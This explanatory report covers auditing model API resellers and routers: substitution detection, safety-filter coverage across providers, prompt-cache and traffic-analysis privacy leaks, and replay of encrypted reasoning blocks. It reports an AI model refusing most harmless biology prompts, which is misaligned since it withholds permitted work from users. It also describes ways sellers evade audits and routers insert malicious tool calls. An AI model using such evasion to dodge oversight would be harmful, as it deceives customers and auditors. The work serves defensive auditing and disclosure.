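A fingerprinting program finds the known model that most closely matches an endpoint. A tester can also check whether two endpoints behave identically, without identifying any substitute model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this check as a two-sample test in *Model Equality Testing*, using a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same source.

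A model gives varying answers to the same question. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference gives answer y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the reseller. The null hypothesis is that P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt in the test. The tester keeps this hypothesis unless the evidence against it is strong enough.

The tester collects answers from both endpoints and measures the distance between the two sets. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, which in simplified form is:

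D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt. S(P, P) compares the reference's answers with each other, S(Q, Q) does the same for the reseller's, and S(P, Q) compares the reference's answers with the reseller's. The researchers measure similarity with a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token or character.

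Suppose two of the reference's answers agree at 30% of positions on average, and two of the reseller's agree at 32%. If a reference answer and a reseller answer agree at 25%, D is 0.30 + 0.32 − 0.50 = 0.12. If they agree at 31%, D is zero.

Two samples from the same model will differ slightly by chance. A tester can allow for this by pooling all the answers, shuffling them into two random groups and recalculating D, perhaps 1,000 times. If only four shuffles produce a distance of 0.12 or more, the p-value is 0.004. At a threshold of 0.01, the tester would reject the null hypothesis.

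In simulations with about 250 answers from each source, the test's median chance of detecting a difference was 77.4% when a model had been quantised or watermarked. The researchers then tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by about as much as a completely different model would.

Zhang and colleagues also ran this test on their shadow APIs, where it rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons. On their own six endpoints, it missed 18.67% of substitutions, many more than LLMmap did. It also found no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME 2025 at any of the three services. This fits poorly with the suggestion that the sellers had switched off the model's reasoning, since that should have made it much worse at competition mathematics. But the test misses too many substitutions to rule the idea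 out.

### Honest differences that look like substitution

A more sensitive distribution test also detects more harmless differences. For example, a host may use different software or add a short instruction before the customer's message, and either can change the answers without changing the weights.

*AgentProv* (2026) shows that text-based tests can wrongly flag honest providers for this reason. According to Parikh, it found that the test by Gao and colleagues rejected honest models 67% of the time when a provider had added instructions. *AgentProv* instead examines which tools a model chooses, and this method distinguished the models in all 630 pairs tested.

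Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, reduced the cost of such tests. They repeatedly ask an endpoint to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, then compare how often it picks each option with the reference frequencies. An audit uses five questions and 250 requests. It cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced. But the test rejected some genuine models after even small configuration changes.

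An outsider can also ask questions that one model can answer and a cheaper one can't. *KBF* (2026) tests models on facts near the edge of their knowledge. On 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money and raised no false alarm when it compared each endpoint with itself.

Wu and colleagues adapted this idea to test 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They flagged a relay if its accuracy differed from the official API's for at least one model. They flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten that charged official prices or more. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers didn't choose the relays at random. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, price didn't predict how much accuracy an endpoint lost. A very low price is a reason to test a relay, but paying more doesn't guarantee that you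 get the real model.

### Response times, token counts and bills

Metadata such as response times can reveal changes that don't show in the text. Zhang and colleagues compared how much response times varied on shadow and official APIs, making 48 comparisons across two benchmarks. In 35% of them, the standard deviation of the shadow API's response times was more than twice the official API's. A seller that switches between suppliers would produce this pattern, but so would a busy server or a relay that retries failed requests.

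Token counts can be more specific evidence because model families split text into tokens differently. Parikh tested an endpoint labeled Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched those of Google's Gemma 4. Its responses also identified the model as Gemma 4, and the token count billed for each message matched Gemma 4's. Any one of these clues might have an innocent explanation, but together they make substitution very likely.

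Token counts can also reveal hidden instructions, since a provider has to pay to process them. Parikh asked several models for today's date. GPT-4o's bill showed 12 input tokens, while Grok 4.7's showed 1,247. The extra 1,235 tokens appeared with every message, so someone was adding the same text each time. Because the requests went through OpenRouter, Parikh couldn't tell whether the router or the developer had added it.

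However, a normal token count doesn't rule out added information, because some of it doesn't appear on the bill. Five models gave the correct date even though the bills covered little more than the question itself.

Resellers can also report any token count they like. Five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether these relays had added text or inflated the count. At one of them, the account balance showed that customers paid for the extra tokens.

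### Checking companies that host open weights

With an open-weight model, the tester can run the published weights as a reference instead of relying on an API. In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter for a total of $7.20, and 92 matched the advertised model.

Only one of the other four mismatches was a clear substitution, with Gemma 4 served as Llama 4 Maverick. Another behaved like the advertised model with its reasoning turned off, and Parikh couldn't explain the remaining two. One of those two was on Mistral's own API, so a developer's official endpoint can also differ from what a tester expects.

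This failure rate is much lower than the 11 in 24 that Zhang and colleagues found, but the audits covered different markets. Parikh tested only open models, while the shadow APIs mostly sold proprietary ones.

Parikh also compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model. Of the 96 endpoints, 22 differed measurably, but 18 of those still matched the advertised model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model, which they attribute to differences in precision and software. Hosts can therefore serve the right model and still give detectably different answers.

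These differences worry developers because customers blame the model. Moonshot AI, which develops the open Kimi models, received complaints about unexpectedly poor test scores. It traced many of these complaints to wrong settings, then found widespread differences between other companies' services and its own. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the verifier it released with Kimi K2.6 so that customers and hosts could find such faults.

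The verifier first checks that the host enforces the right settings. It then runs five benchmarks, each chosen to expose a particular kind of fault. For example, image questions test whether the host prepares pictures correctly, and long mathematics answers reveal memory errors and quantisation damage that short answers would not. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot plans to publish a table of hosts' results and gives hosts early access to new models so that they can fix problems before launch.

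One of the benchmarks checks whether the model calls tools at the right moment and in the right format. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version for the earlier Kimi K2, sends Moonshot's own prompts to a host and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's API. A host may fail this check without having swapped the model, because the fault may lie in the chat template, the fixed format that software puts around each message before the model reads it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes using Moonshot's verifier to debug vLLM, a popular program for running models, and recommends copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates.

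*Token Arena* (2026) gives endpoints a fidelity score out of 100 by comparing the host's token probabilities with those from the developer's API on 1,024 prompts. A score of at least 99.5 counts as faithful, and one below 95 as quantised or modified. Hosts that label a cheaper version as quantised receive no penalty.

For open weights, a tester can check the output more closely if the host shares its random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) reruns a request with the same seed on a trusted copy of the model and compares the tokens one by one. This requires the host's cooperation, so it is more useful for hosts that want to prove their honesty than for catching dishonest sellers.

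### Sellers who try to pass the test

The tests above assume that the seller treats testers like other customers. A dishonest seller could recognise common test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that if an audit uses a fixed, public set of questions, a seller can defeat it with a simple list of them. Testers can respond by keeping their questions secret, changing them often, and making them resemble ordinary traffic.

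A seller could also swap in a different model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an original model with answers from its quantised copy. When 20% came from the copy, the test by Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. More recent methods do better in some cases. When 30% of requests went to a clearly different model, the method by Zhang, Zhang and Qin detected the swap 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

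*API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes a substitute model from an unusual configuration of the claimed one by measuring how improbable the answers are under the claimed model. A higher temperature makes all the answers somewhat more improbable, while a substitute that handles one request in ten makes only a few stand out. The method looks for those few, but it needs the claimed model's probabilities, so it is easiest to use when the weights are public.

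According to Cai and colleagues, token probabilities are the strongest software-only evidence of which model a reseller is serving, because even small changes to the weights affect them. But developers often restrict access to these probabilities to protect their models, which makes it harder for customers to check. Special hardware could provide firmer proof if sellers adopted it.

Even a small share of substituted answers can spoil a safety test. Suppose a reseller sends a random 10% of requests to a weaker model and a tester sends 20 dangerous questions. The chance that the weaker model answers at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the tester gets one harmful answer, it could easily have come from the substitute, even if the endpoint passed an identity check.

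Results also go out of date. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days, seven had gained or lost a flag. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating a few identity questions every day or every few thousand requests. In a short safety test, the tester can mix the identity questions in with the dangerous ones, so that both sets of answers come from the same account and the same hours.

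## How is a mitigation tested across several providers?

Identity questions help a tester establish which model gave an answer. To check whether that model's protections work on every serving path, the tester has to send matching requests to each path, compare the results, and repeat the test after a fix. Researchers have compared many providers in roughly this way for two privacy flaws. No published test of this kind appears to exist for safety filters or hidden reasoning.

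### Planning the audit

An audit starts by defining the protected property, a statement of exactly what should be impossible. For example, "No customer can get an answer to a prompt that the developer's biology filter blocks" is specific enough for two testers to agree on whether it has failed, while "The model is safe on every platform" is too vague to test. Testers should also decide in advance how to score ambiguous answers, because knowing which company an answer came from can bias how they interpret it.

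The tester then lists the paths to the model. For a Claude model, the list might include Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS, both Bedrock endpoints, both services on Google Cloud, both versions on Microsoft Foundry, and every upstream provider that a router can choose. A company's web chat and its API need separate entries if they run different software. Few testers can test every path, but the ones they skip should stay on the list.

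For each path, the tester records the model version, date, region, account type and the customer's settings, such as optional filters and fallback models. On a router, the tester also records which upstream provider served each request.

The test needs one baseline where the protection definitely works, usually the developer's own API, and another where the protection is absent, such as a test server with the filter switched off. Without the second baseline, a tester who finds no leaks can't tell whether the protection works everywhere or the test is unable to detect a failure.

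Testers can often check a mitigation without sending dangerous requests. For example, a developer that updates its biology filter could give the tester 300 harmless prompts that the old filter allowed and the new one blocks. The tester sends them to every path in random order over the same few hours, so that a busy period or a sudden update is less likely to affect only one path. A block is evidence that the new filter is running, but it doesn't show how well the filter resists someone determined to get past it. An operator could also block just those 300 prompts, so the developer should keep some of them secret.

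Ordinary research questions could also help check a platform's filter. According to *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of harmless biology prompts, while the median for American models from other developers was 1.7%. If Opus 4.7 refused far fewer of these prompts on one platform than on others, the filter there might be missing or out of date. But a more accurate filter would also refuse fewer harmless prompts, so a lower rate is only a reason to investigate.

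After the fix, the tester repeats the whole test, including the baseline and the paths that passed before. These invented results show how many of the 300 harmless prompts got an answer:

| Path | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | 300 | 0 |
| Cloud platform | 300 | 0 |
| Router, upstream provider A | 300 | 0 |
| Router, upstream provider B | 300 | 300 |
| Second cloud platform | Not tested | Not tested |

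Provider B is probably still running the old filter. Without the last row, a reader might assume that provider B is the only remaining problem.

### How many attempts are enough

If a tester makes 100 attempts and sees no leak, the leak rate could still be above zero. Let p be the chance of a leak on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in 100 attempts is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

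(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If 100 attempts produce no leak, the tester can rule out leak rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. The upper bound after n attempts without a leak is approximately 3/n, so 300 attempts lower it to 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. A 3% leak rate would be serious for many restrictions, because someone who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

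Repeating the same prompt adds less information than trying a new one. Suppose the tester sends ten prompts ten times each, and each prompt always gets the same response. The 100 attempts then contain only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26%.

*RefusalBench* found that, across 12,684 responses, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. When the analysis treated responses to the same prompt as related, the 95% confidence interval was 15 to 30. But the comparison was between developers, and only four of the models were Anthropic's. When the same responses were grouped differently, the interval widened to 6 to 78. Similarly, sending a thousand prompts to one cloud platform provides a lot of evidence about that platform but very little about cloud platforms in general.

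Testing through a router takes more attempts because the router may send only a few requests to a poorly protected provider. If 5% of requests go to an unprotected provider that always gives the restricted answer, the tester needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If that provider gives the answer only one time in ten, the tester needs about 600. Setting the router to use one provider at a time and testing each separately takes fewer requests.

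Small samples also make it hard to compare two paths. Suppose a tester sees two leaks in 100 attempts on the developer's API and seven in 100 on a cloud platform. If both paths had the same leak rate, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in six. With 20 and 70 leaks in 1,000 attempts each, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

The more providers a tester checks, the more likely it is that a sound one will fail by chance. If ten sound providers each have a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

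1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.5% for each provider, the overall chance of a false alarm falls to about 5%, but the stricter threshold misses more real faults. One compromise is to use the looser threshold to pick out suspicious providers and then test those again with new data. Neither approach helps if the errors have a common cause, such as a scoring program that misreads every provider's answers.

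### When two paths give different results

A missing mitigation is only one reason why two paths might respond differently. The tester has to rule out the others, partly because different companies would have to fix them:

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Random variation | Repeat the requests on both paths and see whether the difference remains |
| Wrong model or version | Ask identity questions from the same account during the same hours |
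| Request altered by a router | Send the same request straight to the upstream provider and compare the answers and token counts |
| Missing mitigation | Rule out the other causes, then ask the operator which filter version it runs |

If a reseller sells an older model as a newer one, a tester could easily conclude that the reseller has bypassed a filter, because the older model may refuse fewer prompts. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless biology prompts, less than half the rate of Opus 4.7.

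Checking one model's identity doesn't verify the other models a reseller offers. *KBF* tested eleven relay platforms and found that Claude Opus 4.6 failed on seven of the ten that sold it, while GPT-5.4 passed on every platform that offered it.

Altered requests are harder to recognise. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes long test conversations through ten third-party gateways, two of which gave unusual results. In one case, the gateway might have served a different model or handled the conversation history in a non-standard way. If a gateway drops the oldest messages to save money, for example, the model may lose a safety instruction that the customer gave at the start.

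Routers can also change the answers. Fu and colleagues cite a study of 428 routers, nine of which inserted malicious tool calls. Two used adaptive methods to evade detection, so a short test might have missed them.

It also helps to record whether each refusal came from the model or the service. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) distinguishes refusals that a model writes from blocks by the service, which return an empty answer or a safety flag. In its tests of 16 models through OpenRouter, the service blocked 9.5% of the 200 prompts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for most OpenAI models. If the service's blocks disappear on one path but the model's refusals stay the same, a missing filter is the likely cause. If both change, the path may be serving a different model.

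### Prompt caches shared between customers

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for a privacy flaw in prompt caching (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). With prompt caching, a server saves some of its calculations for a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the second response starts sooner. If all customers share one cache, a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

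The researchers used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. They sent a prompt from one account so that the server might cache it. They then used a second account to send another prompt with the same first 95%, and measured how long the answer took to start. They also timed entirely new prompts for comparison, and collected 250 timings of each kind in random order. The test put nobody else's data at risk because the researchers controlled both accounts.

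They compared the two sets of times with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the point where the two sets differ most. Suppose 60% of the possible cache hits started within 0.3 seconds, but only 10% of the new prompts did. If the gap was smaller at every other time, the test statistic would be 0.5.

The researchers reported caching only if the p-value was below 10⁻⁸, and they lowered this threshold further when they ran several versions of a test. With 250 timings of each kind, the largest gap must be about 27 percentage points to meet the 10⁻⁸ threshold, compared with about 11 points at the usual 5% threshold. At 10⁻⁸, even 100 tests of sound providers would have about a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm.

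They detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache between all their customers for at least one model. Several providers served the same model, so the results can be compared directly:

| Model | Shared by all customers | Shared only within an organisation | No caching detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | OpenAI, Microsoft Azure | | |
| GPT-4o mini | | OpenAI | Microsoft Azure |
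| Claude 3 Haiku | | Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity | | Hyperbolic, OctoAI, Together |
| Llama 3 8B | Replicate | | Groq |

All seven hosts in the Llama 3.1 tests served the same open model, so privacy depended on the company serving it. The cloud platforms were no worse than the developers' own APIs. Azure had the same flaw as OpenAI for text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into numbers for uses such as search, and neither Azure nor Bedrock showed any caching for the two chat models.

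Anthropic and OpenAI had documented that organisations shared a cache for the two chat models, and the test confirmed this. However, the test missed DeepSeek's cache because response times showed no significant difference, even though DeepSeek's API reported reusing cached text. "No caching detected" therefore doesn't prove that a provider had no cache. The counts reported by the API did confirm that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

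The result also depended on how many times the first account sent each prompt. For OpenAI's embedding model, the test found no cache sharing between organisations when each prompt was sent once or five times, but detected it at 25 times, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹. The researchers suggest that OpenAI spread requests over several servers with separate caches, so with few repeats the second account rarely reached a server that had cached the prompt. A full test with 25 repeats used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 for the chat models.

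The flaw let someone check a guess about another customer's prompt. But Gu and colleagues couldn't reconstruct an unknown prompt one token at a time, because a single mistake would ruin the rest, and because their own guesses ended up in the cache.

In October 2024, researchers reported their results to every provider where they had detected caching. They know of at least five that made changes, such as separating organisations' caches or correcting their documentation. The only fix they attribute to a named company is OpenAI's, for its embedding model.

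### A router that removed the separation

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) used the same method to test whether caches stayed separate when customers went through OpenRouter. By default, OpenRouter's customers share its credentials, so a provider that gives each organisation its own cache puts all these customers in the same one.

In November and December 2025, Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. He compared three arrangements: direct access, OpenRouter's default mode, and OpenRouter with each customer's own key for the provider. The table shows whether one customer's prompt produced cache hits for another:

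| Provider and model | Direct access | OpenRouter, default | OpenRouter, own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, gpt-oss-20b | None detected | Yes | None detected |
| Fireworks, Qwen3 8B | None detected | Yes | None detected |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | None detected | In 4.8% of requests | None detected |

In the tests with customers' own keys, requests still went through OpenRouter but the cache sharing disappeared, so the shared credentials had caused it, not the router's software. A relay that pools accounts could mix its customers' caches in the same way.

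The evidence differed by provider. Fireworks showed a clear timing difference (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵). At Groq, the times didn't pass the threshold, but every response that reported a count of cached tokens showed reuse of more than 90% of the shared text. The OpenAI result is weaker. Only about 12 of 250 requests (4.8%) reported a cache hit, and Fahey had planned to count sharing only if more than half did. But the prompts were random, so the matches couldn't be a coincidence, and direct access produced none. If the two paths had the same rate of cache hits, all 12 would come from the same path only about once in 2,000 times.

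These tests also show why a strict threshold is useful. Groq's direct test between accounts gave a p-value of 0.008, which a 5% threshold would have flagged even though Groq reported no cached tokens.

The results are only a partial retest of the earlier repairs. Fireworks shared its cache between all customers in 2024 but kept each customer's cache separate on its own API in late 2025. This suggests a fix, although the two studies used different models. Fahey also didn't test the OpenAI embedding model that had the original flaw.

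He first reported the problem to OpenRouter on 14 November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged it and asked to see the code, but didn't respond after he gave it access. He doesn't report a fix.

### Topics visible through encryption

The other large comparison concerned eavesdroppers. Encryption hides the words sent between a customer and a provider, but not the size and timing of each message. Many services stream an answer, sending it in small pieces as the model writes it, so the sizes of the pieces and the gaps between them depend on the text.

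In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 models from 11 hosts to see whether this pattern reveals a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions sent once each. They then trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering questions from the encrypted traffic alone, and tested them on versions of the question held out of training.

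The researchers scored the classifiers on precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations about the topic that get flagged. Their main measure combines the two over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. Twelve of the 28 models scored above 98% in the results table, though the paper's text gives the number as 17. One of Amazon's Nova models scored lowest, at 71.2%.

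Four models appeared on both the developer's API and Microsoft Azure:

| Model | Developer's API | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98.0% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 97.1% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

All three OpenAI models were easier to eavesdrop on through OpenAI than through Azure. The researchers don't explain the difference, but it can't be due to one host sending text in larger pieces, because both sent about one token at a time.

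The researchers also projected that if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, an eavesdropper could catch 5% to 20% of those conversations for 17 models without any false alarms. But their data can't establish such a low false-alarm rate. Even if they had tested all 11,716 unrelated questions without a mistake, the upper bound on the rate would be 3/11,716, or 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 conversations. An eavesdropper who caught a fifth of the real cases could then have about 13 false alarms for each correct one. The researchers acknowledge that their figures are projections and call for caution.

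The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. They say they notified 28, but they name only 11 hosts in their results. OpenAI and xAI made fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied for Azure, adds random text of varying length to each piece of the answer to disguise the piece's size.

The main results all predate these fixes. The researchers report a direct comparison only for Azure, where they collected new GPT-4o mini traffic with and without the random text. The score was 97.5% without it and 92.9% with it.

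This comparison shows why a retest needs a new baseline. In the original tests, the same type of classifier scored 91.3% for this model on Azure. Comparing the protected service with that older figure would have suggested that the fix made eavesdropping slightly easier. The new unprotected traffic was easier to classify than the old traffic, perhaps because the researchers prepared the data differently.

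Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that Azure's fix reduced the attack to a level the company no longer considered a practical risk. That judgement is plausible despite a score of 92.9%, because almost half of the conversations in the test were about the topic. GPT-4o on Azure scored 90.1% in the original tests, but its projected precision was only about 1% if one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic. Microsoft was, however, assessing its own service.

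It is also unclear how far OpenAI's fix reached. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full defences in only one. It reports that OpenAI disguised message sizes in its web chat but not on its API, which conflicts with McDonald and Bar Or, who cite a change to OpenAI's API software. *NetEcho* may have examined the API before August 2025. If not, OpenAI protected its web chat but left its API exposed.

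Later work hasn't settled this. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models had produced encrypted traffic. But they ran open models on their own server, so they didn't test any commercial provider's fix.

### What carries over to safety filters and hidden reasoning

Both of these flaws let an outsider learn something about another customer. When a restricted capability leaks, the forbidden answer goes to the customer who asked for it. Customers who learn of a privacy flaw want the provider to fix it, but someone looking for restricted answers has no reason to report the path that gives them. The leak rates from the privacy studies therefore can't be used to estimate how often safety filters fail.

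The results show that the same model can have different protections on different hosts, and that a fix on a provider's own API can fail for customers who use the API through a router. The router result matters most for protections that depend on the account, since content filters still screen every request.

If a router sends all its customers' requests through one Anthropic account, however, a hidden reasoning block tied to that account would presumably pass the account check when a different customer sent it back. Anthropic's conversation check would still apply. A tester could test this with two router accounts and an invented conversation, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

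Existing studies each cover part of the question. Panfilov and colleagues tested reasoning disclosure only on the developers' own services. Zhang and colleagues compared official and shadow APIs, but they caution that a difference between the two could come from either a missing protection or a different model. The main tests in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* all went through OpenRouter, so they can't show whether the developers' own APIs would have blocked the same prompts.

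There is no direct evidence of how often a safety fix fails to reach a cloud platform or router, though developers and platforms may have tested this privately. Outside testers need results from before the fix, which are hard to get because developers don't usually announce filter changes in advance. Testers could collect them by sending the same harmless prompts to the developer's API and to each cloud platform and router every week. If refusals rose on the developer's API one week and on a cloud platform three weeks later, the gap would be a rough measure of the delay.

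## Who is told about a gap, and what do they do?

Suppose a weekly test shows that a cloud platform is still running an old biology filter three weeks after the developer replaced it. The tester has to decide whom to tell. The developer wrote the filter, the platform runs it, and a router may be sending other companies' customers to the platform.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before publishing the details. It is simplest when one company makes a product and can fix it for everyone. When several companies share a serving path, each may be able to fix only part of the flaw and may not know whether the others have acted.

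### Whom to notify

Software companies have long dealt with this problem. A flaw in a popular code library affects every product that includes the library, and each product's maker has to issue its own update. For such cases, *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, advises companies to know the security contacts of their suppliers and customers before anything goes wrong. If there are too many companies for one researcher to manage, a neutral coordinator can pass on the report and arrange a common publication date.

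CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, does this kind of coordination. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) treats writing a fix and deploying it as separate steps. For a filter on Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic would write the fix and AWS would deploy it. By default, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after it receives a report, even if some companies haven't finished, so the slowest company can't delay publication indefinitely. CERT/CC can change the date, for example if attackers are already using the flaw.

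Applied to AI models, this approach might work as follows:

| Fault | Who can repair it | Who else needs to know | Who can confirm the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter on a platform that runs the model itself | The platform, using the developer's update | Routers that send requests there | A tester with an ordinary account on the platform |
| Reasoning blocks that work on several platforms | The developer and every operator with a key | Websites that host published transcripts | A tester who moves blocks between platforms |
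| Router that puts all its customers behind one upstream account | The router | The upstream providers | A tester with two router accounts |
| Faulty open weights on an independent host | The host | The developer | A tester who can run the repaired weights |
| Relay that evades an account rule | Whoever issued the pooled accounts | The developer, if a platform issued them | The issuer, from its account records |

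A company can check a fix on its own servers, but someone with a customer's account has to check that the fix reaches customers.

Each additional recipient increases the risk that the details leak before the gap is fixed. If ten companies each had a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one did would be about 18%. A researcher can reduce this risk by giving each company only what it needs. For example, a router could stop using a faulty provider without seeing the prompts that revealed the fault.

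### The reports about encrypted reasoning

The flaw in encrypted reasoning blocks led to two rounds of reports. Green sent his findings to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. As he recounts in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce his results. He sent the company his scripts, but too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in the replayed blocks or in the way the amount of reasoning could reveal a secret, but told him it might change its documentation to warn application developers to be more careful.

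Green thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable, although he didn't share its trust in application developers. He took the two replies as permission to publish, and his post appeared on 29 May 2026.

Panfilov and colleagues later wrote that the providers had not acknowledged any security implications. This matches Anthropic's reply, but OpenAI objected that it couldn't reproduce the results. Researchers need to give better instructions to a company that can't reproduce a flaw, and to demonstrate the harm to one that sees none.

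Green couldn't provide that demonstration because he had no reliable way to extract the hidden text. He published partly so that someone else could try. By early July, Panfilov and colleagues had succeeded. Before publishing, they gave the three developers, as well as Microsoft and Hugging Face, full technical details and early results from their search of public transcripts. All three developers acknowledged the report.

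Hugging Face hosts some of the transcripts that the researchers searched. Microsoft owns GitHub, where they found more, and also sells models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers don't name Amazon among the recipients of the warning, although its Bedrock service and Anthropic's own API accept each other's blocks. Anthropic may have passed the warning on to Amazon.

The researchers also had to protect the people whose passwords they had recovered. They worked in an isolated environment and deleted the secrets as soon as a language model had classified them and the researchers had the totals. They don't describe contacting the owners. They shared early findings with the developers and the websites hosting the transcripts so that those companies could reduce the risk to users.

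### What "no longer reproducible" covers

In August, Panfilov and colleagues reported that the developers' changes had stopped the attacks described in their paper. This is good evidence that the developers responded to the second report, at least on the services the researchers had tested, which were the developers' own APIs with the models available in early July. The researchers caution that the companies can change their encryption without announcing it, so the result could go out of date.

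Checking every path would take far more work. The July comparison for Claude covered six models, which gives 36 ways to pair the model that produced a block with the model that read it. Blocks could also move between Anthropic's API, Bedrock and Google Cloud, which gives nine combinations of platforms. That makes up to 324 tests for Claude alone, and more if the tester also tries a second account or different wording.

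It is also unclear exactly what the developers changed. In an online summary, Panfilov and colleagues write that the developers have "largely" mitigated the flaw by checking blocks more strictly, for example by accepting a block only in its original conversation and only for the model that produced it. Anthropic's published rules are looser because they let some models read other models' blocks, so the example may describe another company's fix.

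A retest's result can depend on the age of the tester's account, because Anthropic exempts older accounts from its conversation check on some models. So two researchers could send the same edited conversation to Claude Opus 5.5 and get different results, even if neither made a mistake.

A tester can also think a gap is still open after it has been fixed. If someone submits a block from an unlinked account to one of the four models with account checks, Anthropic's server discards the block and answers the rest of the request without returning an error. A tester who expected an error might report that the server accepted the block. To avoid this, the tester has to check whether the answer uses anything from the hidden reasoning.

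Anthropic's later figures show that distillers were still extracting reasoning after August. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), Anthropic estimated that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying the number of extracted reasoning tokens was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Distillers would still get between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens for every million they used to extract.

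These figures don't show that the July attack still worked, because distillers could have used other methods. Anthropic also says its evidence is early, and it can count only extraction it recognises. If some distillers switched to a method Anthropic couldn't detect, the measured fall would be larger than the real one.

### Bug bounties and protection for researchers

A bug bounty normally covers systems that the company offering it controls, so a missing filter on a reseller's service may not qualify for any bounty. The reseller may consider a harmful answer the developer's problem, and the developer may reply that it doesn't run the server.

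Developers have also treated harmful answers differently from ordinary security flaws:

| Programme | How it treated harmful answers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's bug bounty, launched in 2023 | Excluded them, because OpenAI didn't consider them separate bugs that it could fix directly |
| Anthropic's safety bounty, May 2025 | Offered up to $25,000 for a method that got past a new filter on many forbidden questions |
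| Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025 | Excluded requests worded to get past a model's refusals, but paid for some attacks that exposed users' data |

None of these launch rules clearly covered a filter that works on the developer's API but is missing from another company's platform. Companies often revise their programmes, so a researcher has to check the current rules before testing.

A flaw that exposes another customer's data is more likely to qualify for a bounty, because security teams already treat such flaws as their responsibility. A researcher who finds a missing filter should probably report it to both the developer and the platform, and ask each which part it can fix. Even if neither pays, each will find it harder to assume the other is handling the problem.

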